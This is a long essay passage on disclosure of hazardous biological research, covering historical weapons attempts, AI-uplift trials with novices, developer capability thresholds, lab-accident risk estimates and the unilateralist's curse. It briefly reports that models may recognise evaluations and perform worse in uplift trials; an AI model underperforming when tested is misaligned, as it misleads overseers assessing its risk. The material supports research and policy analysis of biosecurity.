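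The cult attempted several biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, and investigators have linked no deaths to them. Its chemists made a nerve agent that killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and injured thousands. But a large plant the cult built to mass-produce the agent never worked as planned.

Aum's record shows that money and science degrees do not guarantee a working weapon. Better written knowledge might still have helped, because some of the scientists worked outside their specialities and may have made mistakes that a clear manual or a patient adviser would have prevented. The chemical attacks also show that a group can learn enough to kill people despite repeated failures. Danzig and colleagues compare the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty but some are loaded. One cult in the 1990s is too little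 evidence to estimate how often such groups would succeed.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, began testing how far published facts could take a small team. For the Nth Country Experiment, named for the unknown next country to acquire the bomb, the laboratory asked a total of three young physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only open literature. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced designers told them what the result would have been.

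The physicists finished a design in 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the laboratory judged it credible. One of them, David Dobson, later recalled hearing that the bomb would have produced an explosion comparable to the one at Hiroshima.

This is good evidence that capable physicists could complete a basic design from published facts two decades after the first bomb. These physicists did it without the long apprenticeship described by the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed, although a modern warhead is much harder to design than a simple bomb.

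The Nth Country Experiment provides little evidence about how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon, because the physicists never had to obtain plutonium, shape it or assemble anything. They also received reliable results for every test they proposed, whereas a secret programme would have to run its own tests and work out why some had failed.

Both cases fit the view that facts help most with design, while skill and materials matter most in production. Controls on nuclear materials can stop a group that has a complete design, but biological materials are harder to control because organisms can reproduce and exist in nature. Preventing biological attacks therefore depends more on attackers lacking skill, so anything that makes skill easier to acquire is more worrying.

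### Buying skill or asking for it

Many biosecurity researchers think this obstacle is shrinking. A commercial kit can reduce a procedure that once took practice to a short list of printed steps. Contract laboratories will make materials or run experiments for a fee. A beginner can ask an AI model questions at any hour, including those that once would have gone to a supervisor. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that cheaper bioengineering and better AI are together lowering the barrier to biological weapons.

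Users of kits and services still need judgement. A kit makes one step reliable, but the user has to choose the right kit and notice when the result is wrong. Someone also has to fit the steps together, which is the organisational problem that Ouagrham-Gormley describes. A group that buys skill from a company has to reveal something about what it wants, so companies that check their customers and orders have a chance to spot a suspicious request.

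AI advice is harder to police, especially when the model runs on the user's own computer. Automated laboratories could also do some of the manual work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on several technical tasks, including some in laboratory automation.

Other writers think such worries go beyond the evidence. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that worst-case scenarios now dominate policy on unconventional weapons. Researchers can test part of the disagreement by giving some beginners an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing what each group can do.

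### Novices working at a computer

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much a source of information or an AI model improves a person's performance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the term does not specify how a study was designed or exactly what it measured.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues reported large gains from using AI models. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy, and alternated between working with AI models and working with the internet alone. The other 47 had technical training and could program, and each usually did one longer task under one of these two conditions. The study used eight sets of biology problems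 and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest.

People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. Average accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is a ratio of odds. On a test of practical virology problems, novices with AI scored 27.7 per cent, novices without it 5.1 per cent, and experts without it 22.2 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so time may account for some of the novices' lead over them.

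The models working alone often beat the novices using them, so much of the gain came from novices passing on the models' answers. The novices sometimes made those answers worse. When novices with AI reported complete confidence, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

In the one set without a gain, the researchers gave both groups the published paper on which the task was based. The internet-only group scored 58.2 per cent and the AI group 53.4 per cent, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which AI would otherwise have made easier. If so, a single well-chosen paper can give a reader much of the help that a model gives. This is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

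Zhang and colleagues conclude that AI may be lowering the barrier of expertise and tacit knowledge. Their results support this better for expertise than for tacit knowledge, because every task took place on a computer and nobody had to handle a sample or keep anything alive.

### Novices working in a laboratory

The largest trial with physical work found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had the filters that block dangerous biology switched off.

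The participants worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together represented how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence, and used a harmless virus. They received training only in safety and general use of AI. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

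Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance: the share of people who completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI seemed to help with some steps. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent, and statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, they found that for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step.

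Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to a substantial benefit. They planned this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it less convincing than a preregistered result.

### Why the two trials differ

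Participants did well on the computer tasks by giving correct answers, which a model can supply. In the laboratory, they had to turn the answer into a series of actions, continue them for days and recognise when something had gone wrong. An error in an early step could ruin every later step that depended on it.

The models' advice was also uneven. They gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on a task that involved assembling DNA they often recommended the wrong sequences or materials. Beginners often could not spot these errors, though specialists might have. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to order the right ones.

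Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues think that video demonstrations may convey sterile technique and the appearance of healthy cells better than text does. The results complicate the claim that tacit knowledge has to pass from person to person, because more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow cells in a few weeks. The researchers had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor.

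Some participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. But participants who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap between the two trials.

### Why low completion weakens the null result

So few people finished the laboratory sequence that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have had the higher completion rate. The researchers had chosen the number of participants expecting many more to finish, as the table shows.

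| Completed the central tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and expert forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had truly doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. The result counts against the very large effect that some people feared, but it cannot distinguish a moderate effect from none.

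The low completion rates alone are also no reason for comfort. Nine of 153 beginners completed the central tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. They had advantages that a real attacker would lack, such as a working laboratory and a supply of materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, study at home, work with others and ask for help, all of which the trial ruled out.

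### Newer trials and newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in both trials. The laboratory participants relied mainly on OpenAI's o3 and on the Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 families, with GPT-5 becoming available partway through. By November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* had reported that newer models designed proteins that bound to their targets in laboratory tests. That use is benign, but it involves the kind of detailed molecular reasoning that the older models often got wrong. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate for later models.

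No published laboratory trial of similar size has tested the models of late 2026. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the human studies since 2023, and the other laboratory trials had eight and ten participants, too few to be conclusive. Planning exercises are easier to run, and in one, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. In the framework's own trial, 527 teams planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 67 specialists judged the plans. The benefit from AI stayed below the level of concern overall, and biology gave the least cause for concern.

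Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small planning trial that the company ran before releasing its Beam model. The trial compared beginners who used Beam with beginners who used Kimi K3, an existing model. It was too small for a statistically significant result, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It could also show only what Beam adds to another capable model, which makes it vulnerable to the problem of the moving baseline. Reflection says laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

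A newer difficulty is that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model may perform worse in an uplift trial it recognises than it would elsewhere. A low score could then understate the help the model could give an attacker.

### What developers conclude about their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for AI models. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

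Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, although it finds it hard to be sure. It believes its safeguards keep the resulting risk low but "not negligible". Anthropic decided that the previous model, Mythos 5, fell short of the higher threshold, but called that decision "much less clear" than earlier ones and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

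Tests of Mythos 5.1 somewhat support the idea that skill still matters. Biology experts gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. The model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge it caught these mistakes more often, while others carried them forward. When scientifically trained fellows at the company tried to plan a new weapon with the model's help, reviewers rated their plans only marginally feasible.

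In another exercise, however, biologists worked with AI specialists for 16 hours on a defence against an imaginary crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell which teams included plant disease specialists. The best team without a specialist beat a team that had one. AI may therefore help a trained biologist work in an unfamiliar field more than it helps a beginner become a biologist. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests that people with some university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and check the answers.

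Real misuse may follow the same pattern. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. The cases do not prove that any of the scientists wanted a weapon, but they are a reason to worry about trained users as well as the beginners most trials study.

The next version, Mythos 5.2, did somewhat better in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the reports people wrote with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model remains below the higher threshold, but wants Anthropic to say what score would have crossed it. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed the earlier decision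 on Mythos 5.1 and asked for more tests with people and for independent risk assessments.

OpenAI has treated some of its models as highly capable in biology and chemistry since at least July 2025, when its *ChatGPT agent System Card* gave ChatGPT agent that rating. Marshall and colleagues report that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 the same rating in 2026. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for biological and chemical weapons, but above the level at which the company takes precautions.

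OpenAI commissioned a simulation of several weeks of laboratory work to test GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November. The model had to design experiments, operate instruments and recover from mistakes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company acknowledging that it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result. Two experts in pandemic science also tried to get new ideas for biological threats from the model, and found it weak at combining known concepts creatively. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model was highly capable but not a distinct leap over its predecessors in biology.

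Most of these judgements come from companies that want to sell the models, and they rely largely on written plans and simulations. But they agree that current models are much better at finding, combining and explaining existing knowledge than at producing dangerous new ideas, which matters when deciding what to publish.

### Withholding a protocol or withholding a finding

Lewis and colleagues suggest that when skill is the main obstacle, the protocol (the written instructions for an experiment) can be more hazardous than the finding. The protocol records some of what the researchers learned through practice. A beginner would still fail with it most of the time, so it would mainly help trained groups.

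This supports announcing a finding but withholding the method. But even in 2012, the World Health Organization's advisers thought a knowledgeable scientist could reconstruct the methods missing from the shortened H5N1 papers. AI may now let less knowledgeable people do some of this work, especially when the method combines standard techniques that other papers describe.

When the method is standard, the finding may be the only part that an attacker could not get elsewhere. Withholding the protocol would then do little to hinder an attacker. Withholding the finding would do more, but it would also deprive defenders of the warning, so a researcher might do better to tell selected defenders privately.

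Withholding a protocol still makes sense when it contains unpublished tricks that the researchers learned from their own failures. Current models have no source for these details, and a specialist might need months to rediscover them. The researchers should also keep such details out of supplementary files, training videos and public answers to other scientists' questions. The beginners in Hong's study rated YouTube above any one chatbot, so a video of a delicate technique could reveal more than the written method it accompanies.

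Before deciding whether to leave a method out of an article, a reviewer could give a few trusted scientists only the finding and a current AI model, in a secure setting, and ask them to outline the method on paper. If they recover most of it within days, omitting it will not delay a trained attacker for long. If they cannot, omitting it is more useful, at least until better models arrive.

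## How well the added risk can be estimated

Trials with beginners can show how much a source of information helps with one task. A decision about publishing also depends on how often people will attempt an attack and how likely each attempt is to cause a global catastrophe, which are much harder to measure. Insurers estimate the risk of a house fire by counting fires in many similar houses. No biological weapon has ever caused a global catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count.

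A record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Under a standard statistical rule, if an event has not happened in a given number of years, its yearly risk could still be as high as three divided by that number, with 95 per cent confidence. Eighty years without a catastrophic biological attack are therefore compatible with a risk of up to 3.75 per cent a year. Showing that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years without an attack, during which technology stayed the same.

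Failed attempts provide some evidence, but there are few of them. Even if ten comparable groups had tried and failed, the chance of success could still be as high as 26 per cent. The known groups also differed greatly in money and skill, and outsiders may never hear of programmes that ended quietly. In *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a study for the National Institutes of Health, the ethicist Michael Selgelid concludes that the likelihood of any particular malicious act is arguably impossible to estimate.

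Experiments to measure the added risk could themselves be dangerous. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who worked on the Microsoft protein study, told the 2025 National Academies workshop that "you really can't ground-truth a lot of these" concerns. His team could not make the altered proteins to find out whether they would be effective weapons. Developers can test a model on harmless tasks instead, as Nick Sofroniew's company does, but someone still has to judge whether success on those tasks would mean success on dangerous ones.

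Another participant objected that people should not assume they "can't judge anything". If experts think there is a 50 per cent chance that a design is worse than any existing virus, they can abandon it without testing it. This argument is right for obvious dangers, but it is much less helpful when one expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million.

Agreement among experts can't replace a test. Sofroniew said that his company's reviewers agreed fairly easily, perhaps because the company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks. That instruction could also have led them to overlook rare catastrophes.

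### Two estimates of the risk from laboratory influenza

Estimates can differ enormously even when researchers have some accidents to count. In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. Two months later, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated how often an accident with a highly transmissible influenza virus would start a pandemic.

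Workers in American high-containment laboratories had four reported infections during 2,044 laboratory-years, which implies about a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection in each laboratory each year. Separate models gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying these chances gives each laboratory a yearly pandemic risk of about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent.

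Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. But they assume that the virus would infect 24 to 38 per cent of 7 billion people and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, which gives about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. The error has little effect on their main result, an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year of work in one laboratory.

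Ron Fouchier, whose team had made one of the H5N1 viruses, told a symposium that he preferred "no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". He later calculated, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, that a worker in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years.

For each year of work, the first estimate is about 40 million times the second. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were doing similar research in 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, ten years of work in all 14 would have a 1.4 to 13 per cent chance of causing a pandemic. At Fouchier's rate, the chance would be less than one in 200 million.

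### The assumptions behind the gap

Both calculations start from the same accident reports. Fouchier then reduces the risk in seven steps, which together account for the whole difference.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Count only infections with viruses, and count per worker | 14 | The reports listed no viral infections |
| Better containment and training | 10 | Assumption, with no exact data |
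| Vaccination prevents infection | 3 | Vaccines are about 65 per cent effective |
| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | Early treatment is about 80 per cent effective |
| A vaccinated and treated worker releases less virus | 100 | Assumption that he considers conservative |
| Quarantine | 100 | The worker meets at most one person, not about 100 |
| The virus spreads less well than a pandemic strain | 2 | Tests in ferrets |

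In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factor of 10 for better containment "arbitrary" and said the factor of 100 for quarantine also lacked data. They estimated that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than 100 times. Removing the first two factors and reducing the third from 100 to eight would change Fouchier's result from once in 33 billion years to about once in 2.6 million years.

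They also accused Fouchier of counting some protection twice. Many workers in the original accident reports had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, so the infections occurred despite those measures. Fouchier had also taken the absence of viral infections to mean a rate below one in the period observed, but the statistical rule allows a rate three times as high.

Multiplying all the factors is reasonable only if each safeguard works as well when the others have failed. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the accident. Rozell's *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* cites an estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of escapes would go undetected. If one in ten goes undetected, drugs and quarantine together can reduce the risk at most tenfold. Multiplying Fouchier's figures for the two gives a 500-fold reduction.

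A laboratory's safeguards can also fail together when a virus leaves it. In three accidents at American government laboratories in 2014, staff sent out dangerous material because they thought it was harmless. Fouchier considered such errors irrelevant to his own facility because they involved different laboratories or had infected nobody. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought the errors showed how even good safeguards fail.

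Fouchier justified his last adjustment by arguing that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the experiments would then also be a worse guide to natural pandemics, and therefore less beneficial. Similarly, an editor who doubts that an attacker could make a laboratory result work in people should also doubt how much it will help a vaccine developer.

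These figures all concern accidents, not the misuse of published information. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted a separate calculation for misuse, including the chance that someone would ever recreate a virus from a published method. That would be harder, because there are records of infected laboratory workers but no similar record of people who tried to use a paper to make a weapon. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* also finds that the risk from accidents is clear but small and that the risk from weapons is hard to quantify.

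### How the Gryphon assessment treated misuse

During the funding pause, the US government paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific $1.1 million for an independent assessment. Gryphon finished a draft of more than 1,000 pages in eight months (Rozell, 2020, *Dangerous Science*). Gryphon calculated the risk of accidents, but it used numbers for only part of its analysis of deliberate misuse and described the benefits in words.

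The federal biosecurity board had asked for an assessment of the risk that someone would steal a virus and of information risk, the danger that published studies would help someone do harm. Gryphon examined both but gave no probability that a publication would lead to a catastrophe. Casagrande (2016) explains in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the study measured how much riskier research on altered viruses was than research on natural ones. It did not compare the risk of publishing a paper with the risk of withholding it.

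Nobody knows how often malicious people will steal infectious material, so Gryphon calculated how often they would have to do so for theft to be about as risky as accidents. It estimated that accidents with a strain as dangerous as the 1918 virus would cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Theft would pose a similar risk if it happened at least once every 50 to 200 years. This threshold is useful because a security expert can judge whether one theft every 50 years is plausible.

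A reviewer could estimate the risk a paper adds by starting from an assumed rate of attempts to use it in an attack. Suppose each attempt would have a 1 per cent chance of causing a pandemic. With one attempt every hundred years, the paper would add a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. The reviewer can then ask whether attempts are likely to be more or less frequent.

People can easily mistake such a condition for a finding. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, so it doubles the accident risk. It then multiplies by four to include research outside the United States, which gives a worldwide pandemic risk of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. If Gryphon's judgement rests on the condition about theft, the doubling is right only if thefts happen as often as that condition requires.

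Critics complained that Gryphon had worked too quickly, ignored some existing data and used units that obscured the risk. Some scientists thought the report must be balanced because neither side was fully satisfied. Rozell points out that dissatisfaction on both sides is a good sign in a political compromise but little evidence that an estimate is true. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk expert who helped plan a symposium on the research, had warned that no such analysis could determine what the country should do.

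### The chance that the analysis is wrong

When a calculation gives a tiny risk, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can matter more than the result. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the safety of particle colliders as their main example. An analysis can fail because of a wrong theory, a model that leaves something out or a slip in the arithmetic. The full risk has to include those possibilities:

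total risk = (1 − w) × r + w × q

Here r is the risk that the analysis gives, w is the chance that the analysis is wrong, and q is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose an analysis gives a risk of one in a billion but has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the risk if it is wrong is one in a thousand. The second part of the formula is then one in a million, so the total is also about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

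The formula gives a much higher risk than Fouchier's estimate, even for someone who trusts his analysis almost entirely. If there is a one in a thousand chance that his analysis is wrong, and the true yearly risk would then be Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 0.01 per cent, the total yearly risk is about one in 10 million. This is still small, but it is more than 3,000 times his estimate. One in a thousand is also probably much too low a chance of error, because other experts dispute many of his assumptions.

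Refining the calculation hardly changes the estimated risk when most of that risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Independent checks help more, because they lower the chance that it is wrong. Safeguards that would work even if the analysis were wrong also help more, because they lower the chance of catastrophe in that case.

The formula can also make harmless things look dangerous. A mistake in the safety analysis of a paper on medieval poetry would not give the paper a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe. Reviewers need a reason for the value they assign to q, such as a known way the information could help an attacker. Without one, they could use the formula to justify restricting anything.

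An analysis of a disclosure can underestimate the added risk by overlooking an attacker who could use the paper, or overestimate it by overlooking a laboratory that would use the paper to develop a treatment. If the two mistakes are equally likely and would change the risk by the same amount, the expected added risk stays close to the original estimate. The possibility of error therefore supports caution about publishing only when there is more reason to expect overlooked attackers than overlooked defenders.

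### Why a risk matrix hides rare catastrophes

A risk matrix, like the one in RAND's review process, replaces probabilities with a few broad scores. This loses little information about common events, since a 50 per cent chance and a 60 per cent chance of the same harm differ by only a fifth. It loses much more about rare catastrophes, because RAND's lowest band covers both a 0.01 per cent chance and a 1 per cent chance. For a catastrophe that would kill 10 million people, the expected deaths are 1,000 at the lower chance and 100,000 at the higher.

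RAND's intermediate group can also include both a 50% chance of minor harm and a very unlikely catastrophe. If the minor harm were ten deaths, the first would cause about five deaths on average, while the second could cause 100,000.

Atanda and colleagues therefore recommend comparing unlikely catastrophes with one another and treating the matrix as only one view of a study's risk. Narrower bands for small probabilities would also help. If each band covered a tenfold range, such as from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, two estimates in the same band would differ by at most a factor of ten. Narrower bands would not remove reviewers' own uncertainty, however, so reviewers who cannot tell whether a risk is 0.01 or 1 per cent should report the whole range.

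### Deciding without a precise figure

A wide range of estimates can still settle a decision if every value in it favours the same choice. The cheaper laboratory process described earlier could save 20,000 lives by making medicines cheaper, but might help someone cause a catastrophe that kills 10 million. Full publication saves more lives on average than secrecy if it adds less than a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the break-even value. If experts' estimates of the added chance run from 0.001 to 0.05 per cent, they differ fiftyfold but all favour full publication over secrecy.

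Adding another option can make the decision even easier. In the earlier example, licensing the process to established drug makers would save 15,000 lives and add a tenth as much risk as publishing it would. The table shows expected lives saved minus expected deaths from a catastrophe.

| Chance of catastrophe added by full publication | Publish fully | License | Keep secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 19,000 | 14,900 | 0 |
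| 0.1% | 10,000 | 14,000 | 0 |
| 1% | −80,000 | 5,000 | 0 |
| 2% | −180,000 | −5,000 | 0 |

Full publication is best if the risk it adds is below about 0.06 per cent, secrecy is best if that risk is above 1.5 per cent, and licensing is best in between. If experts can say only that the added risk is between 0.01 and 1 per cent, licensing would lead to at most 4,100 more expected deaths than the best option, while full publication could lead to 85,000 more.

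The result depends on how well licensing keeps the process from attackers. If full publication would add a 1 per cent risk, licensing is better than secrecy only if it adds less than 15 per cent of that risk. The experts would do better to investigate how often licensed companies leak their methods than to argue about whether the risk of full publication is 0.1 or 0.3 per cent, because licensing is the best choice at both values.

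Reviewers can sometimes rank the options without knowing the size of the risk. In the example of the design that others would rediscover in ten years, telling only defenders was safer than publishing, however large or small the yearly risk. This works when the uncertain factor changes the risk of every option in the same proportion. But a ranking by risk cannot show whether the safest option is worth its drawbacks.

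An assessment can also suggest a safer way to reach the same goal. Rozell doubted that a numerical assessment could resolve the influenza dispute, but thought it could help scientists design safer experiments, such as ones that use a less dangerous virus. Once a paper is written, the equivalent step is to restrict the part that accounts for most of the estimated risk.

### When publishing might lower the risk

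The hardest cases are those in which the range spans zero, so publication might either raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe. The expected effect still need not be zero. Suppose publication is equally likely to lower the chance by 0.01 percentage points or raise it by 0.10 points. On average, it then adds 0.045 points, or 4,500 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill 10 million people.

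People who accept all the same figures can still disagree about how cautious to be. Selgelid shows this with an invented example about whether to do research on H5N1. Without the research, there is a 10 per cent chance that the virus evolves naturally and kills 100 million people. The research could improve pandemic control, but it also adds a 1.1 per cent chance that an accident or an attack starts a pandemic. In the worst case, which has a 0.06 per cent chance, 2.5 billion people die.

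The research lowers the expected number of deaths from 10 million to 9.66 million, so a decision-maker who wants to minimise expected deaths would approve it. Someone who wants to avoid the worst possible outcome would refuse, because that outcome is 2.5 billion deaths with the research and 100 million without it. Someone who wants to avoid raising the probability of a global catastrophe would also refuse. That probability rises from 10 to 11.1 per cent if the threshold for a catastrophe is 10 million deaths, and from zero to 0.1 per cent if it is a tenth of humanity. The decision-maker therefore needs to estimate how many people each catastrophe would kill, as well as how likely it is.

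Selgelid compares this with a bet on one roll of a die, in which you win $20,001 on any number except six and lose $100,000 on a six. The bet is worth 83 cents on average, but most people would be foolish to risk their homes on it. Gains and losses tend to average out over many small bets, but humanity may not recover from a large enough loss, which is a good reason to give the worst outcomes extra weight.

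But always avoiding the worst outcome is a poor rule, because it ignores how unlikely that outcome is and what people give up to avoid it. Selgelid also cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection to the strictest form of the precautionary principle, which forbids any action that might cause serious harm. If withholding a paper might leave the world without a treatment in a pandemic, that principle forbids withholding it as well as publishing it. Sunstein prefers a rule that applies only to catastrophes above some minimum likelihood, but someone still has to choose that minimum.

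Caution is easiest to justify when the possible increase in risk is much larger than the possible reduction, or when a short delay could show which is more likely. If the two are about equally large and likely, the expected added risk is close to zero. If, in addition, no study will narrow the range soon, the ordinary benefits of publishing are enough reason to go ahead, unless publication also makes the worst outcomes more likely.

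## Who should decide

Careful people who study the same dangerous finding and want the same outcome can still disagree about publishing it. If each of them is free to publish, the finding will be published even if only the most optimistic one thinks it should be. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that well-meaning people will take a harmful action too often when any one of them can take it alone, and calls this the unilateralist's curse.

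Suppose 25 people hold the same hazardous result, which all of them ought to keep secret. Each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that all 25 stay quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 28 per cent, so the chance that somebody publishes is about 72 per cent. For N people who each have a chance p of making the mistake, the formula is:

chance that someone publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^N

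To bring the group's chance down to 5 per cent, each person could make the mistake only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

Nobody in this example is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to an auction, where the bidders' estimates may be right on average, but the bidder with the highest estimate wins and has probably paid too much. The curse is strongest in close cases. In their model, if the harm from publishing is as large as the typical error in people's estimates, one person has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking it for a benefit, and the chance that at least one person in a group of five does so is 58 per cent. If the harm is three times the typical error, that chance is only about 3 per cent even in a group of 25.

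The 72 per cent figure also depends on the errors being independent. If all 25 people rely on the same adviser, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance of at least one error could be as low as 5 per cent.

### Ways to avoid the curse

People who hold the same result can compare their reasoning before anyone acts. Bakerlee and Alexanian advise newcomers to biosecurity to do this with senior colleagues, because even if 24 people keep an idea to themselves, a 25th can spread it irreversibly. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that explaining a hazard to the others may itself be the disclosure they are debating.

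People can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. A scientist who wants to publish can imagine that several others made the same discovery and chose not to publish it, then consider why they might have held back. In one version of the model with four people, each should act only if the benefit appears at least as large as the typical error in their estimates. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely avoid the problem. They still need some idea of how many others have the result, and discoverers often don't know this.

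A third remedy is for each person to leave the decision to the group, even if they remain convinced that the group is wrong. If the 25 people vote and follow the majority, the chance of wrongly publishing falls below one in a billion, provided their errors are independent. When a vote is impossible, each person can try to predict how it would go.

The main objection is that some of the best disclosures in history were unilateral. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, defends unilateral action and observes that people often mention the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues accept that such acts may have done more good than harm overall,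 because people in the past were too deferential. They think excessive deference is less of a problem in modern science, which rewards originality and being first. The objection is also stronger for political secrets than for weapons knowledge, because officials have an interest in hiding a failing war, while scientists usually have an interest in publishing.

### The horsepox dispute

In 2016, David Evans's team at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, a virus that scientists believe no longer exists in nature. It does not make people ill, but it is related to the virus that causes smallpox, a disease that vaccination eradicated. Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, reports that the American drug company Tonix paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had samples of horsepox but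 would not let the team use them commercially. Two leading journals rejected the paper before PLOS One published it in January 2018.

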